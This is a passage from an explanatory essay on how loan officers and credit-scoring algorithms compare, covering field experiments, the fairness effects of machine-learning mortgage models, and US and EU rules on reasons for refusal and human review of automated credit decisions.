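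Over the next two months, the suppliers with the slider had a 13% larger fall in late payments than the others. The gain came from private firms without social media accounts, about which the scoring company knew least. The slider made no detectable difference for private firms with accounts. A supplier may learn about a firm without accounts by dealing with it. One customer had promised that "we will eventually pay you guys" because the supplier had been generous from the start.

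The slider made late payment worse among customers that several suppliers were competing for. Suppliers with the slider also gained more orders, so they may have accepted the risk in exchange for sales. The program only estimated risk, and whether the extra sales were worth it depended on the suppliers' aims.

Two months is a short time to test credit decisions. The suppliers without sliders weren't bound by the recommendations either. On average, the credit suppliers gave differed from the recommended amount by 62%, so the experiment compared two levels of human discretion. Costello also sits on the scoring company's advisory board.

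At a Chinese small-business lender, loan officers made the lending decisions until 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2020 until mid-2023. The company then brought officers back to make the final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation. One reason was a new legal cap on interest rates, which limited how much more the AI could charge risky borrowers. The company also wanted a wider range of customers, for whom facts outside the file probably matter more.

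*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines 18,490 loans that 24 officers at one lender approved in 2024. The lender's AI assesses each applicant using more than 20,000 variables, and then a randomly chosen officer interviews the applicant online for about half an hour. The AI had advised against about 61% of the approved loans.

The officers' loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan under the AI's terms. But the officers lowered the profit on about 43% of loans. The table shows how their contribution varied relative to other loans, in percentage points of the amount lent.

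| What the researchers observed | Change in the officer's contribution to profit |
|---|---|
| Officer noted that the family would help repay | +0.46 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.44 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same hometown | −1.00 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals | −0.70 |
| Borrower also had loans elsewhere | −1.47 |
| Officer decided in the busiest hours | −0.23 |
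| Officer decided around a national holiday | −0.38 |

Chen and colleagues treat the last two rows as signs of mental fatigue. Busy hours have a much smaller effect than hometown ties or peer pressure, which the company deliberately creates with a large screen showing each officer's progress. Even so, the effect of busy hours is about as large as the officers' entire average contribution of 0.21 points. Busy hours may reflect hurry as much as tiredness, and the same doubt applies to the lunchtime dip that Baer and Schnall found among credit officers.

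In July 2024 the company began to judge officers by their default rates as well as the number of loans they approved. Hometown ties then did less damage, and some of the facts officers gathered became more valuable. But officers' departures from the AI's advice became more harmful, and the signs of fatigue grew stronger.

The officers' average gain is less certain than these patterns. Chen and colleagues couldn't observe what would have happened under the AI's terms, so they assumed that the same borrowers would have defaulted. The officers also approved 27% more credit per loan but earned only about 9% more. If the company had a fixed sum to lend, the AI's smaller loans might have earned more in total.

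Loan officers seem to help most when they overrule an algorithm rarely and in the right cases. In an interview with ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes a field experiment in which some loan officers could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. Seeing the factors didn't make officers disagree with the algorithm much more often, but it helped them spot cases where the factors didn't fit together. They refused fewer good applicants without approving significantly more bad ones. Decisions got worse when officers disagreed too often.

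LendingClub offers another test, because it selects some borrowers at random for human verification. *Second Opinions* reports that reviewers raised interest rates for borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles, and that the increases predicted defaults the algorithm had missed. This is evidence of human insight if, as the researchers argue, the higher rates didn't cause the defaults. But *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that most lenders' overrides are either no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage.

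### Who gains from a better model

A more accurate model can widen the gap between groups even if nobody intends it. Andreas Fuster, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and two colleagues compared an ordinary statistical formula with machine learning on nearly 10 million American mortgages from 2009 to 2013. Their summary, *Predictably unequal?*, reports that the machine-learning model rated about 65% of White and Asian borrowers as safer than the formula did, but only about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

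Suppose the old formula gives 100 people the same 5% risk. A better model may find that half of them have a 2% risk and the other half 8%. The average is still 5%, but some people get cheaper loans and others more expensive ones. If one group has more people in the riskier half, its members pay more on average. Fuster and colleagues found that this finer sorting explained most of the unequal effect, and that the model's ability to infer a borrower's race from other data explained much less.

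They also simulated a competitive market. In the results shown in Goldsmith-Pinkham's *Economics, Discrimination and Inequality* (2021), machine learning raised the approval rate for Black borrowers from 77.7% to 79.3%, and for White borrowers from 90.3% to 91.1%. But the average gap in interest rates between the two groups grew from about 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points. On a $200,000 mortgage, the increase comes to about $90 a year.

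The simulation has the same gap as the lenders' records. Its data covered only granted mortgages, so it can't show what either model would have done with rejected applicants.

Accuracy can also differ between groups because their credit files differ. In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that American credit scores predict default less precisely for groups that lenders have historically underserved. The main reason was thin credit files, which contain few past loans, rather than the way the scoring model worked. They estimated that making scores equally precise across groups would remove about half of the gap in mortgage approvals.

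A standard formula, which Goldsmith-Pinkham also uses, shows why a thin file hurts a safe borrower:

estimated risk = w × risk suggested by the file + (1 − w) × group average

The weight w given to an applicant's own file is close to 1 if the file is informative and close to 0 if it isn't. Suppose the file suggests a risk of 10%, and the average for similar applicants is 25%. With a full file and a w of 0.9, the estimate is 11.5%, well under the invented 20% cut-off. With a thin file and a w of 0.3, it is 20.5%, and the lender refuses. A cleverer program using the same file can't do much about this, but an officer or a program that collects two years of rent receipts might.

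Human lenders can be unfair too. The Chinese officers made worse loans to people from their own hometowns, presumably because they were lenient with them. In a field experiment at an Asian microloan company, which Lu and Zhang report in *1 + 1 > 2?*, officers showed gender bias that fell when they were given more information together with the machine's explanations. Jansen and colleagues cite research finding that algorithmic lenders discriminate less than traditional ones, including work by Robert Bartlett and colleagues on American mortgages. But in the version Bartlett's team published in 2022, the racial gaps at online lenders were smaller for only some kinds of mortgage and similar for others.

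If a bank replaces loan officers with a program, it may therefore remove favouritism and still charge Black borrowers more on average. Whether that is progress depends on whether fairness means treating people with the same estimated risk alike or narrowing the gap between groups.

### Reasons in American law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to send refused applicants an adverse-action notice that either gives the specific main reasons for the refusal or explains how to get them. Applicants have no right to a human decision, so a program can both make the decision and write the notice.

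The notice is useful if the reasons are accurate and the applicant can act on them. An applicant can easily check "insufficient income" against a payslip. But a complex model may reject an application because of a combination of factors, such as a short time in a job and a large loan. A notice that lists only the time in the job would be accurate but incomplete, and the applicant might wait a year before reapplying when a smaller loan would have been approved immediately.

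Notices can't reveal a pattern across applicants either. American regulators used to address such patterns partly through disparate impact, the principle that a lending rule can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without good enough reason, even unintentionally. The regulation that implements the Act had referred to this "effects test" since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule removing the test from the regulation, effective 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) lists three major changes in the rule, none of which concerns the notices.

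Lenders still face some risk of disparate-impact claims. Private plaintiffs may try to bring them under the Act itself, Venable warns in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), and many state laws still recognise them, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. But the change matters more for machines than for loan officers. The unequal effects that Fuster and colleagues found came from better sorting, with no intent to discriminate, and disparate impact was the doctrine suited to catching them. A borrower can't detect those effects from a letter that gives her own income as the reason for refusal.

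### Reasons and review in European law

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts solely automated decisions, but the restriction seems easy for lenders to avoid. When a credit agency calculates a score and a bank officer signs the refusal, each can say that the other made an automated decision, or that nobody did.

The Court of Justice of the European Union closed most of this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The test is therefore how much the officer relies on the score, and the officer's signature alone doesn't make the decision a human one.

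Even so, lenders can use such scores. Article 22 permits automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

A second case established what a person must be told about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet assessed her automatically. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). In February 2025 the Court ruled that the explanation must let her understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The agency doesn't have to hand over the algorithm, and doing so wouldn't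 be enough. It has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. If it says that this would expose a trade secret, an authority or court must weigh its interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation.

The Court suggested that it could be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result. Huq notes that investigators can rerun a program with one fact changed, so a machine can meet this standard more easily than an officer can.

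The EU's AI Act also classes programs that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud, so its oversight duties cover them. The duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. They don't require anyone to consider each application before the system does.

### How much human review is enough?

None of these laws, then, requires a person to judge every application first. They entitle applicants to reasons and, in Europe, to appeal to a person. Reviewing only the appeals takes much less staff time than reviewing every refusal. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applications a day and an officer needs half an hour to review each one, the length of the Chinese interviews. Reviewing every refusal would take 500 hours a day, or about 71 people working seven hours each. If 5% of the refused applicants appeal, the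 reviews would take 25 hours, which four people could do.

That is a fair bargain only if the reviewer can learn something the formula lacked, as in Catherine Taylor's housing case. The applicant might show that a debt belongs to someone else with the same name, or produce the rent receipts missing from a thin file. An appeal should therefore let applicants add and correct facts, and give the officer the power to act on them.

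Appeals miss people who don't know that anything went wrong, or who assume the bank is right. The bank could find some of them by also sending reviewers a random sample of refusals. When a reviewer reverses a refusal and the bank lends, the bank also learns whether someone its model rejected repays.
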